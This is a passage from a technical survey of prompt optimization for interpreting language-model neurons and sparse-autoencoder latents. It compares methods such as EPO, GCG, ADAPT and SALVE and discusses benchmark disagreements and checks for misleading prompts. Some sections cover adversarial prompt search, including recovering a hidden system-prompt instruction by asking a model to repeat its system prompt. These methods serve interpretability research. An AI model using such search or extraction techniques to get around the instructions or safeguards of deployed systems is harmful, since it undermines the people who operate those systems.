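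Cardoso and colleagues, by contrast, used an eighth of the original number of candidates. Half of their edits were gradient-guided replacements, and the rest were insertions, deletions, and replacements drawn from the model's predictions. This version of EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on only 36.8% of 486 latents. They attribute this to the shared selection step, which quickly fills the slots with minor variations of one prompt. For GCG, they used the same number of slots for six independent searches and reported the best result.

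The criticism is fair if the only goal is high activation, because most of EPO's slots then use compute on fluent prompts that can't compete on activation alone. But in the comparison by Graham and colleagues, EPO usually reached a higher maximum activation than GCG among acceptably fluent prompts. The population is worth the compute only for someone who wants to choose among levels of fluency. ADAPT keeps more variety by dividing its prompts into three groups and not letting a prompt from one group displace the best prompts of another.

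### Setting k, λ and prompt length

Thompson and colleagues warn that EPO fails to produce fluent text when the settings are poor, but they never tuned the settings systematically. Their advice on k comes from what they call rough experience. In separate work on adversarial attacks, they used a k of 32, which converged faster than 512 but gave much less fluent prompts. This is likely because the tokens with the highest gradient scores are mostly those expected to increase activation a lot, while words that merely fit the sentence rank lower. They suggest it would be best to start with a small k, to find a strongly activating prompt quickly, and increase it later to leave room for improvement.

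The simplest way to choose a range for λ is to ask how much activation one nat of fluency is worth. If a latent peaks at 200 and a researcher would give up 10% of that to lower the cross-entropy by 1, the matching λ is 20. A range from a tenth of that value to ten times it leaves room for error. After a short trial run, the two ends of the population show whether the range fits:

- If the slot with the highest λ still holds a strongly activating prompt, the range may stop too early, and even more fluent prompts may be available.
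- If several slots at the high end hold a prompt that doesn't activate the feature, the range extends too far. In the layer 2 example, every λ above 4.14 selects the same inactive prompt.
- If the slots at the low end hold only gibberish, they matter only as a source of activating words for the other slots, and one or two of them are probably enough.

The freed slots can go to values where the trade-off is most interesting. For the layer 2 neuron, extra values near 1 would have kept the prompts with activations of 3.93 and 4.71 in the population.

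Schedules are an alternative to a population. ADAPT uses a single λ that rises during the run along an S-shaped curve, up to a maximum of 3:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Here t is the iteration, t<sub>mid</sub> is the iteration at which λ increases fastest, and s sets how sudden the increase is. Early in the search, activation can be increased with almost no constraint on fluency, and the text has to be made more fluent later. This schedule needs only one λ at a time, but someone still has to choose the maximum, and the run doesn't show what a different maximum would have produced.

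A longer prompt needs more iterations because each iteration changes only one token. In 300 iterations, a 12-token prompt can go through 25 replacements per position. Graham and colleagues' experiments used 36 tokens and 150 iterations, which allows about four. Keeping 25 per position would take 900 iterations, and each candidate would be three times as long, so the run would need roughly nine times as much computation as the 12-token run. The interval between restarts should grow too. With a restart every 30 iterations, a 36-token prompt would restart before the program had replaced an average of one token per position.

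Extra length helps little when a feature depends only on the last few tokens. Shabalin and colleagues examined a latent for warnings about explicit material that seemed to be one such feature. A high fluency penalty was easy to satisfy, but the earlier text did little to help interpret the latent.

The number of iterations needed depends on whether the prompts have to be fluent. In the run that Thompson and colleagues plotted over time, much of the late progress was at low cross-entropy, where the prompts are more fluent, so finding fluent prompts takes the full run. Someone who only wants to know how strongly a feature can fire may be able to stop early.

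### Reading the frontier

A finished run gives a list of prompts ordered from most fluent to most activating. Dividing the gain in activation between neighbouring prompts by the increase in cross-entropy shows where more activation stops being worth the loss of fluency. In the layer 2 list, going from a perplexity of 42 to 79 adds 4.1 units of activation per nat, while going from 2,057 to 156,520 adds only 0.19. The last two prompts are therefore poor choices for interpretation, even though they have the highest activations.

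Some neighbours also work as small experiments. The list for neuron 5 in layer 27 begins with these prompts:

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 25 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 29 |
| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 38 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 62 |

Replacing the full stop with the word fragment "m" switches the neuron on and barely reduces fluency. Changing "best" to "surprise" adds 0.75 to the activation, so the word before the fragment matters too. In the layer 2 list, switching between "agencies" and "organizations" changes the activation by only 0.05, so the neuron hardly distinguishes the two words there. Comparisons like these are more informative than the top prompt alone, and any that are missing are easy to make by editing a prompt by hand and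 rerunning the model.

However, the prompts on one list are not independent evidence. Five of the eight for the layer 2 neuron begin with "HRC) and other discoursing", and eight of the twelve for the layer 17 neuron contain "hit on TV, streaming online". The run may have found the streaming phrase once and then varied the words around it, so its repetition is weak evidence that the layer 17 neuron detects text about streaming television. Repeating the search from other random starts is a better test of such a guess than reading further down the same list.

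A list can also leave out useful prompts. Suppose a search finds these three:

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2.5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, since none is both less fluent and less activating than another. But B never scores highest, because it beats A only if λ is below 0.5 and beats C only if λ is above 2.5. Adding slots with other values of λ therefore can't help. Going by the rounded figures, all 45 prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for the six neurons score highest at some λ, so prompts like B are probably missing from their lists. A researcher who needs the best prompt with a cross-entropy below 5.5 would want B, and could find it by saving every candidate's activation and cross-entropy during the run and applying the limit directly to that record.

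## Getting out of local optima

Even with restarts, a single EPO run can end with a much lower activation than EPO is able to reach. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, starting from different random prompts each time. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. This neuron's activations above 5 come almost entirely from phrases such as "for example", so someone who did only the worst run would probably have missed its main trigger.

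GCG's results also vary between runs, even from the same starting prompt. Cardoso and colleagues took 50 latents from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, most of them hard for GCG. For each latent, they ran GCG three times from a prompt that the model had written and three times from a string of random tokens. Runs with the same starting prompt differ only in which random edits they test. The median gap between the best and worst of three such runs was 20% of the strongest dataset example's activation.

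The model-written start beat the random one in 62% of configurations. This is weak evidence that model-written starts are better in general, because the experiment compared only two prompts, chosen as the best and worst of six in an earlier test. The result could also be chance. If each latent counts once, 62% is a split of 31 to 19, and 50 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

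### Why single edits get stuck

Thompson and colleagues blame single-token edits, and give the case of an important word that consists of two tokens. Suppose a feature detects "lasagne", which the tokenizer splits into "las" and "agne", and the prompt currently ends in "fresh bread". These made-up numbers show the problem:

| Last two tokens | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
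|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh bread | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.60 |
| las bread | 1.2 | 5.1 | −3.9 | 0.69 |
| fresh agne | 1.5 | 5.3 | −3.8 | 0.97 |
| las agne | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 4.58 |

At a λ of 1, "las agne" is by far the best ending, but both routes to it go through a prompt that scores worse than the current one. The token gradient doesn't help, because it estimates the effect of each replacement with all the other tokens unchanged. At a λ of 0.1, every step improves the score. EPO's population helps partly because a slot with a low λ can hold the half-finished word until a child completes it.

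The fluency penalty can't be the only cause, since the GCG runs had no penalty and still ended at different activations. Cardoso and colleagues point out that some latents fire on a single vocabulary token, so nearly every edit leaves their activation unchanged until the search happens to try that token. The directions of SAE latents also overlap, so unrelated text can weakly activate a latent. A search that starts on such text may keep improving it and never reach the text that the latent mainly detects.

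### Edits drawn from the model's predictions

Thompson and Sklar later added three kinds of edit to EPO, which Cardoso and colleagues included in their version:

- **Swap:** choose a position, sample a token from the model's predictions for that position, and put it in place of the old one.
- **Insertion:** sample a token in the same way, but place it between two existing tokens.
- **Deletion:** remove a token.

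Swaps make up 20% of the edits in that version, and insertions and deletions 15% each.

Sampling edits from the model's predictions makes it easy to finish a word. Once "las" is in the prompt, the model probably gives "agne" a high probability for the next position, so the search will soon sample it. But the search has to keep the prompt with "las" and no "agne" until then, and sampling edits this way does little to help with that.

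Beam search protects unfinished words better because it keeps many prompts at once. Cardoso and colleagues tested a method called BEAST, which they reduce to a simple loop:

1. Keep a set of k<sub>1</sub> prompts, called the beam.
2. For each prompt, sample k<sub>2</sub> likely next tokens and append each one to a separate copy.
3. Score all k<sub>1</sub> × k<sub>2</sub> copies, keep the best k<sub>1</sub>, and repeat until the prompts are long enough.

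With k<sub>1</sub> set to 128 and k<sub>2</sub> to 32, each round scores 4,096 prompts. A prompt ending in a partial word such as "las" stays in the search if it ranks among the best 128, and the next round will probably complete the word. One forward pass gives both a prompt's score and the predictions for extending it, and BEAST needs no backward passes. But because BEAST only appends tokens, it can't fix a poor opening.

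*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 optimizers with the same compute budget on tasks other than feature visualization. Variants of GCG did best. Beam search did worse, but it often stopped after using less than a tenth of its budget.

### ADAPT

ADAPT combines beam search with gradient-guided edits. With the settings that Cardoso and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Start from 5,000 single-token prompts and run three separate beam searches, each with a beam of 30. New tokens can go at the end of a prompt or in the middle. Keep the best prompts from any round, and label each with the beam it came from, which becomes its group.
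2. Choose at random between gradient-guided replacements and swaps from the model's predictions. Make 32 children of each prompt. If a prompt has fewer than 10 tokens, insert predicted tokens instead of swapping them.
3. Score each child by its activation minus the fluency penalty, which rises during the run.
4. Reserve two slots for each group's best prompts so far, however they compare with those of other groups.
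5. Fill the free slots with the children that improve most on their own group's previous best, and limit how many of these slots one group can take. There are 4 free slots if the next iteration needs gradients and 14 if it doesn't.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 25 iterations, then return the prompt with the highest activation.

In EPO, a good prompt can disappear when all of its children are worse, and a group with a slow start can lose its place to near-copies of the current leader. The reserved slots prevent both. The free slots go to groups based on how much each has improved, so a group that is behind but improving can get extra children.

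The late penalty lets the search pass through half-finished words early on, as in the λ = 0.1 column of the lasagne example. When Cardoso and colleagues instead used a constant penalty in GCG from the first iteration, larger λ led to lower activations.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. Part of the advantage over GCG and EPO may come from a larger search. If each beam grows to 10 tokens, ADAPT's beam searches score an initial 5,000 candidates and about 26,000 more, and its later iterations add about 12,000. GCG and EPO scored 9,600 each. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in candidates, because many of ADAPT's candidates are short and half of its later iterations need no backward pass. BEAST scored about as many candidates as ADAPT and did much worse, so the number of candidates alone doesn't explain the result. Cardoso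 and colleagues didn't remove ADAPT's components one at a time, so it's unclear whether the beam start, the groups or the late penalty matters most.

### Rewriting the prompt with another language model

A language model can change many tokens at once and still produce whole words. Graham and colleagues built two variants of EPO based on this idea.

EPO-Assist pauses every 50 iterations, shows GPT-4o the current prompts ranked by activation, and asks for new ones of similar length. These must include grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, at least one close imitation of the top prompt, and some that test different guesses about what the feature detects. GPT-4o doesn't see a description of the feature, so it has to infer what activates it from the ranked list. The new prompts join the population, and EPO continues to edit them.

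The choice of rewriter affects the balance between fluency and activation. In the story task, where the target is an output word, replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered the average cross-entropy from 8.46 to 5.38, but also reduced the average gain in the logit difference from 2.18 to 1.71. GPT-4o-mini mostly made the text fluent, while GPT-4o stayed closer to the prompts the search had found.

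EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model. LLaDA learned to fill in randomly masked tokens using the text on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the program:

1. ranks the tokens in a prompt by the feature's activation at each one, and freezes the top 25%;
2. freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the sentence structure;
3. lets LLaDA refill all the other positions.

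In a 36-token prompt, this method freezes the 9 tokens with the highest activations and about 7 others at random, and replaces the remaining 20 or so. Keeping the tokens with the highest activations works for a feature that detects a particular word, but it is riskier for a feature that responds to context. For example, the Marvel latent can be active on "the" because "Stark" appeared earlier in the prompt, so freezing "the" and replacing "Stark" would remove the cause of the activation. It would be better to choose which tokens to freeze by measuring how much the activation falls when each one changes, but this requires more forward passes.

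Both variants improve on EPO only slightly. EPO-Assist reached a higher activation than EPO on 57% of latents (95% confidence interval 47% to 66%), and EPO-Inpainting did so on 60% (51% to 70%). They also add little running time. Over 150 iterations, calls to LLaDA increase it by about 3% and calls to GPT-4o by about 13%.

A later experiment suggests that the timing of the rewrite matters. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, looked for a 20-token suffix that makes a model answer English prompts in German. The search used GCG, but its objective was to match the activations produced by a steering vector, a direction that one adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Akar optimized one suffix for 20 prompts at once, then tested it on 30 new ones. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter:

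| Procedure | New prompts answered in German |
|---|---|
| GCG for 250 steps | 73.3% |
| GCG, with a rewrite after step 125 | 96.7% |
| GCG, with a rewrite after the last step | 70.0% |

With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter, the success rate was 83.3% when the rewrite came halfway through the search and zero when it came at the end. The search can apparently repair a poor rewrite if it has enough steps left. However, the rewritten suffixes matched the target activations about as closely as the ordinary ones, so rewriting produced text that worked on more prompts but did not find a clearly better optimum of the objective. Each result comes from a single seed.

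Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, go further and avoid token edits altogether. Their method is called SALVE, like Flovik's method for image classifiers, but the two are unrelated. In their main test, a model with a hidden instruction to love a certain animal had continued thousands of number sequences. The task was to recover the instruction from the numbers. SALVE has three steps:

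1. Optimize 128 free embeddings so that the model predicts the numbers as well as possible.
2. Put these embeddings where the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) normally goes, and ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. Build the answer one sentence at a time with a beam search. In each round, sample 16 continuations of each of the 4 best partial answers, and keep the 4 that predict the numbers best when used as the system prompt.

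SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GCG never did, with or without a fluency penalty. Without the penalty, GCG found gibberish that closed almost half the gap in prediction loss between an empty prompt and the true one, so it improved the objective without getting near the answer. Most of SALVE's success seems to come from asking the model to put the embeddings into words. Sampling many complete answers and keeping the best, instead of using beam search, also succeeded in 18 of 20 runs.

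Hu and colleagues didn't try SALVE on neurons or latents, and it may not work well on them. Free embeddings can activate a feature in ways that no real text does, as Baeumel and colleagues found in BERT. A model may also be better at describing an instruction than at describing a feature that fires on commas or word fragments. ADAPT is therefore still the best-supported choice for SAE latents, even though it is older.

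### Two test beds, two rankings

ContextBench and the ADAPT benchmark are the two main comparisons of search methods on SAE latents. Both sort latents by how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and how concentrated the activation is within a passage. Three levels of each property give 27 combinations.

Graham and colleagues picked the 205 latents in ContextBench by hand, with at least two for each combination and a preference for interesting ones. They come from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the detailed results cover only the 102 Gemma latents. Cardoso and colleagues sorted the first 1,000 latents in each of six Gemma 2 2B layers automatically, then sampled 81 from each layer, or 486 in all. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about EPO and GCG:

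| | ContextBench | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma latents | 102 | 486 |
| Layers | 15 and above | 3, 7, 11, 17, 21, 25 |
| Prompt length in tokens | 36 | 10 (8–15 for EPO) |
| Iterations | 150 | 50 |
| Prompts per EPO run | 8 | 6 |
| Prompts per GCG run | 1 | 6 |
| Runs per latent | 3 | 1 |
| Activation measured at | the highest token | the last token |
| Cross-entropy filter | 3–9 | none |
| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |
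| GCG beats EPO | 6.3% | 63.2% |

In ContextBench, EPO-Inpainting performs best, followed by EPO-Assist, EPO and GCG, although the first three are close. In the ADAPT benchmark, ADAPT is clearly first and GCG second, while BEAST and EPO are almost tied.

The fluency filter probably explains little of the disagreement, even though GCG doesn't optimise for fluency and only 124 of its 306 prompts in ContextBench pass. The percentages fit a total of 79 latents, so Graham and colleagues seem to have left out those for which GCG had no acceptable prompt, rather than counting them as wins for EPO. The filter could still remove GCG's best prompt for a latent and leave a weaker one to be compared. If that were the main cause, the gap between the methods should close when every prompt is counted, but it is slightly wider. The average normalised activation is 3.33 for EPO and 2.18 for GCG without the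 filter, compared with 3.11 and 2.11 with it. However, a few very high values can dominate these averages, and the paper gives no unfiltered win rates.

The number of independent GCG attempts also differs. Cardoso and colleagues report the best of six prompts, while Graham and colleagues had three, one from each run. The spread between GCG runs gives a rough estimate of the effect. If final activations are roughly normally distributed, a median gap of 0.20 between the best and worst of three runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best of six would then beat an average run by 0.15, and the best of three by 0.10. This 0.05 advantage is much smaller than the 1.15 difference between the unfiltered averages in ContextBench. The spread is probably larger in ContextBench because the activations are higher, but three extra attempts alone are unlikely to reverse the result.

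A bigger difference is how many candidates each method tests. In the ADAPT benchmark, EPO and GCG both maintain six prompts and test the same number of candidates. In ContextBench, EPO maintains eight prompts and GCG one. If each prompt had the same number of children, EPO tested eight times as many candidates. Both results could then be correct, with EPO beating GCG when it tests many more candidates and losing when both test the same number and are compared only on activation. Cardoso and colleagues attribute EPO's loss to its slots filling up with variations of one prompt, which fits this explanation.

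The number of iterations matters less than it seems to, because the searches make a similar number of replacements per position, about four in ContextBench and five in the ADAPT benchmark. But if both papers kept the original restart every 30 iterations, EPO restarted four times in a ContextBench run and only once in the ADAPT benchmark, which left it 20 iterations to recover. That would also favour EPO in ContextBench.

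The choice of readout can reverse the ranking, as it did when Graham and colleagues targeted the mean activation instead of the maximum. But repeated words probably helped GCG there, so we can't infer the ranking for a last-token target from that result. The effect of prompt length is just as hard to isolate because neither paper varies length and readout separately. When the target is the maximum activation, a trigger can go anywhere in a 36-token prompt, but in the ADAPT benchmark it has to affect the last of about 10 tokens.

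The choice of layers is another possible cause. Half of the ADAPT latents come from layers 3, 7 and 11, which ContextBench leaves out, and GCG did better in early layers than BEAST or EPO. A separate EPO win rate for layers 17, 21 and 25 would show how much the choice of layers contributes.

Unequal budgets are most likely the main cause, though the layers and readout may also contribute. A direct test would run GCG on eight independent prompts and EPO with its eight slots on the ContextBench latents, then compare the best activations with and without the filter. Until someone runs this test, the 92.4% shouldn't count as evidence that a population beats independent searches with the same budget.

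### Seeds and budget

Several short searches are usually a better use of compute than one long one. In Akar's German experiment, GCG's loss changed little after about 100 of 250 steps, so the remaining steps could have been used for another start. One standard EPO run evaluates 76,800 candidates, enough for eight GCG searches of 9,600 candidates each.

The number of seeds needed depends on how often a single run succeeds. If a third of runs find a feature's main trigger, five runs will all miss it 13% of the time, and eight runs 4% of the time. Five seeds is a reasonable minimum for a feature that matters, and eight is better for one that seems hard.

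For a single feature, a sensible procedure is:

1. Run five to eight independent searches with little or no fluency penalty. Start most of them from different texts written by the model and one or two from random tokens. ADAPT's separate groups serve a similar purpose within a single run.
2. Stop a search when its best score hasn't improved for about 30 iterations, and give the remaining budget to a new start.
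3. Compare the best prompts from all the starts, and look for triggers that recur. If the prompts contain different triggers, keep the best prompt for each.
4. Ask a language model to rewrite these prompts as natural text. Use both versions as the starting population for EPO, with a range of λ values, and leave enough iterations for the search to repair whatever the rewrite damaged.
5. Report the number of seeds and the lowest, median and highest final activations, along with the best prompt.

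The dataset example that activates the feature most strongly, if one is available, is a useful check on the search. If every seed ends with a lower activation than this example, the search has missed a better text, and its prompts are a poor guide to what the feature detects. Starting another search from the example guarantees a prompt that activates the feature at least as strongly, provided the program saves the best prompt it has seen. However, the result is no longer independent of the dataset.

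## Recognising degenerate optima

A search can find a prompt that drives a feature to the top of its range but reveals little about what the feature normally detects, because the objective rewards only activation and predictable text. Such a prompt is called a degenerate optimum. Several kinds are common, and a few extra runs of the model are usually enough to recognise them.

### Repeated and inserted words

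In experiments on an instruction-tuned Gemma 1 2B, some of the strongest prompts for a latent that detects "quite" were little more than that word repeated. After a search finds a trigger, it still has to fill the other positions. Another copy of the trigger may add some activation, and it adds little to the fluency penalty because repeated text has low perplexity.

Deleting all but one copy of the repeated word shows whether the repetition matters. If the activation barely falls, the feature detects the word itself. If it falls a lot, the feature may detect repetition, and repeating a different word would test this. The same SAE has a latent that fires when any token repeats, so a loop is the correct result for that latent. For "quite", the researchers chose to show more fluent prompts that activated the latent less. Rejecting candidates that use a content word twice would also work, except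 for features that detect repetition.

When the target is a word in the model's output, the easiest shortcut is to put that word in the prompt, since language models often repeat words from their context. Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories from their story task for this shortcut and two others.

| Method | Inserted the target word | Used a second meaning of the word | Reversed the story with a conjunction |
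|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 8 | 2 | 0 |

For GCG, the paper's text instead gives one case of each of the rarer shortcuts. In one conjunction case, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which changed the prediction from "secure" to "vulnerable". Most of the rewritten sentences used none of these shortcuts. The sample is too small to show that EPO-Assist inserts the target less often than EPO, because a gap of 8 to 2 or wider would appear about one time in 15 even if the true rates were equal.

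Banning the target word stops the search from inserting it into the prompt. When the target is "dog", Thompson and colleagues reject every prompt that contains the string "dog", in upper or lower case. Without the ban, their search often just repeated the target. Prompts found under the ban can be informative, such as one for "grand" that ends in "Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", where the next words would presumably be "grand opening".

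A neuron or latent has no target word to ban in advance, but a researcher can ban whatever trigger the search finds and search again. If several new searches find no text that activates the feature almost as strongly, the feature probably detects that one word. If they find synonyms or translations that do, it probably detects something broader.

### Misleading associations

Another story in ContextBench concerns a politician's healthcare plan, which economic experts find either "rash" or "sound". To make "rash" more likely, EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, but in the story "rash" means "hasty". The objective doesn't distinguish the two meanings because both use the same token.

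One way to test whether the search used the wrong meaning of a target word is to look at which other words became more likely. For example, if the target is "rash" in the sense of reckless, and "blister" became more likely but "reckless" didn't, the search used the wrong meaning. The remedy is to target several words that share only the intended meaning. ContextBench already lists five acceptable words for each story, but its main experiments use only the first.

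One of the strongest prompts for the repeated-token latent contained the word fragment "shenan", which didn't repeat. This is probably because the latent's direction also happens to raise the logit of "shenan". Gemma uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so the embedding of "shenan" points partly along the latent's direction. If some of that embedding remains in later layers, the token raises the score without any repetition. A prompt for a latent that detects "Hmm" contained the fragment "unwarran", probably for the same reason.

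That search used a substitute for the latent's real activation, so the latent may not activate on "shenan" in the full SAE. A researcher can check by running several neutral sentences that contain the fragment through the SAE. If the latent stays off, the remedy is to search on its value before the threshold is applied.

### Mixtures and filler

A search can also combine several triggers in ways nobody would write. For the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", Thompson and colleagues found prompts containing "ie for example" and "example f.ie." They suspect that the neuron responds to several phrases and that each extra phrase raises its activation. Removing the fragments one at a time shows which activate the neuron on their own.

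The fluency penalty doesn't reliably prevent the search from stacking several triggers in one prompt. One prompt ending in "(ie example, if" has a cross-entropy of 3.81, about average for the Pile. Its activation is 6.71, lower than the 7.34 of an ordinary sentence ending in "so for example", so it's unclear how much the extra trigger helped. Banning the strongest trigger and searching again is a better way to get a separate prompt for each trigger.

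The same neuron also responds weakly to many other kinds of text, so a search that gets stuck at an activation of 3 may return a prompt about an unrelated subject. This can be detected by comparing the prompt's activation with the highest from other seeds, but not by reading the prompt alone. Prompts with activations far below the highest are useful for mapping a neuron's weaker responses, but should be left out of a description of its main one.

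Filler is harder to notice when it is fluent. One prompt for this neuron is "immunohistochemical staining performed at the specified primary focus in parentheses (eg", with an activation of 5.93. Someone who saw only this prompt might think the neuron detects medical text. But once "eg" is in place, the other tokens can do little except lower the cross-entropy, and any predictable sentence will do that. Keeping the last few tokens and changing the topic of the rest tests whether the topic matters. Shorter prompts leave less room for filler, and comparing prompts from several seeds makes it easier to spot, because the topic changes while the tokens that activate the neuron stay the same.

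### How overlapping features produce nonsense

Some strongly activating prompts contain no visible trigger at all. One possible cause is interference between features in superposition, whose directions overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value read out for feature j as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

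Here h is the layer's list of numbers, a<sub>i</sub> is how active feature i is, and v<sub>i</sub> is its direction, scaled to length one. The sum is the interference, and each other active feature contributes to it in proportion to its overlap with feature j.

Suppose feature j is absent, but 40 other features are active at 5, and each overlaps with j by either 0.05 or −0.05. Each then adds or subtracts 0.25. In ordinary text the signs are mixed, so the total is typically about 1.6 in either direction, and a learned offset of −5 keeps feature j off. If a search finds text for which all 40 overlaps are positive, the total is 10, and feature j activates at 5 after the offset. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use the same mechanism to explain why misleading changes to images look like noise. The features involved have nothing in common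 except their overlap with the target.

The best evidence linking superposition to adversarial vulnerability comes from small artificial networks, where researchers can control superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues derived the most damaging change to an input from the overlaps between features. A standard attack found almost the same changes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Gorton and Lewis showed that, conversely, training a toy network to resist attacks reduced its superposition.

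Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between classes in image classifiers with the side effects of attacks on classes that were neither source nor target. The correlation was 0.89 when the network had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

These experiments show that superposition is sufficient to create such inputs, but not that it is necessary, and none of them used a language model. A search over text also has less freedom, because each token activates many features and no edit can slightly adjust just one. Cardoso and colleagues expect interference between SAE latents mainly at lower activations, which fits their finding that strongly activating prompts were usually interpretable. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are clean, interference will explain fewer nonsense prompts for neurons than researchers once assumed.

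Trying a nonsense prompt on a second, separately trained model is a partial test for interference. If the prompt activates a latent in the first model but not its closest counterpart in the second, interference is a likely cause. Toy networks with unrelated arrangements of features shared only 5% of successful attacks, while those with nearly identical arrangements shared 98%. If the prompt activates both latents, interference is still possible, because separately trained image classifiers have developed similar overlaps between features.

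### Finding the tokens that matter

Most of these tests require knowing which tokens cause the activation. The substitution test that Thompson and colleagues use, with 32 replacements at each position, comes down to two numbers:

$$\text{smallest drop}_i = f(t) - \max_v f(t_{i \to v}) \qquad \text{largest drop}_i = f(t) - \min_v f(t_{i \to v})$$

Here t<sub>i→v</sub> is the prompt with token v at position i. For a 12-token prompt this takes 384 runs of the model, about one second at the speed of their searches. These made-up results for a prompt with an activation of 6 show how to read the two numbers:

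| Smallest drop | Largest drop | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.9 | The feature needs this exact token |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | The position matters, but several tokens work |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | The token is filler |

The replacements come from the gradient's list, so they are tokens predicted to improve the objective. The largest drop they cause therefore underestimates the drop an ordinary word would cause. Adding some replacements drawn at random, or from the model's own predictions, reduces this bias.

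Changing one token at a time also fails when a prompt contains several sufficient triggers. If the prompt is "quite" repeated many times, replacing any single copy may change almost nothing, so every copy looks like filler. Deleting tokens cumulatively solves this. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) optimized ten-token prompts to make Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation, then kept removing tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, and the last token could almost never be removed. For a feature, one could delete tokens as long as the activation stays above 90% of its original value.

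They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The median number of substitutes was 15 and the mean was 303, so a minority of tokens were almost pure filler. Tokens with few substitutes could usually be replaced only by related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

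*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that replacing a single token with a marker for an unknown word usually changed the effect of optimized prompts more than that of natural prompts. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the result from Rakotonirina and colleagues. The marker is an unusual token and may disturb a position that would accept hundreds of ordinary words. The earlier experiment also measured any shift in the model's probabilities, while Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for changes in the text it wrote. Trying many ordinary replacements is therefore a more informative test for filler than trying one unusual token.

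### Edits, seeds and controls

After attribution has identified a word as a candidate trigger, two edits can help show whether the latent responds to the word or the concept. One puts the word in a text where the concept is absent, and the other expresses the concept without the word. A latent that fires only on the first text detects the word. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable pair for a latent that supposedly detects backtracking in an argument. "Please wait by the entrance" contains a typical cue, "wait", without any backtracking, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the cue.

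Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, made such edits systematic. They insert a few of a latent's strongest tokens into ordinary web text and measure how much the activation rises. If it doesn't rise noticeably, a language model guesses what the latent detects and writes counterexamples. Text without reasoning counts against the latent if it reaches half of the latent's maximum activation on the original reasoning samples, as does a paraphrase of real reasoning if it stays below 5% of that maximum. The same thresholds would work for any proposed description of a feature.

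If searches from different seeds reach similar activations with the same trigger, the trigger is unlikely to be an accident of one search. But they can all find the same shortcut, so agreement doesn't replace the edits. Disagreement is informative only among searches that reached a high activation, because a search that ended far below the others may have failed. Prompts with equally high activations and nothing in common suggest a polysemantic feature.

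The strongest prompts may also be unrepresentative of how the feature usually behaves. Thompson and colleagues note that, for this reason, attempts to explain neurons often include dataset examples from several activation levels. Reading a few examples at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum would show whether they also contain the proposed trigger. Without a corpus, one can measure the feature on a few thousand passages written by the model.

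Controls show how much of an apparent pattern comes from the search itself. EPO pushed activations along random directions in Pythia-12B far beyond their usual range in every layer that Thompson and colleagues tested, so a high activation alone is no evidence of a concept. One useful control is to run the same search on about 20 random directions in the same layer and mix the resulting sets of prompts with the set for the real feature. Someone who doesn't know which is which then describes each set. If the random directions get equally confident descriptions, a confident description of the real feature is weak evidence that it represents a concept. This control is imperfect because a random direction overlaps with real features, and the search may find one of them.

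Using an untrained copy of the network as a control avoids that problem, since the copy has learned no concepts. Cardoso and colleagues point out that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks, and argue that feature visualization avoids this because its prompts cause the activation. But a prompt found by searching an untrained network would also cause that network's activation, so causation alone can't rule out a meaningless explanation. The fluency penalty in this control has to come from the trained model, because an untrained one can't distinguish fluent text from nonsense.

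### A neuron that stayed undeciphered

Neuron 1000 in layer 3 of Pythia-12B shows how far these checks can go. Thompson and colleagues applied token attribution to six of its optimized prompts and describe three groups of possible triggers:

- words for components, such as "nodal", "modules", "element" and "subsystem"
- list markers, such as "1:" and "2:"
- the word "depending"

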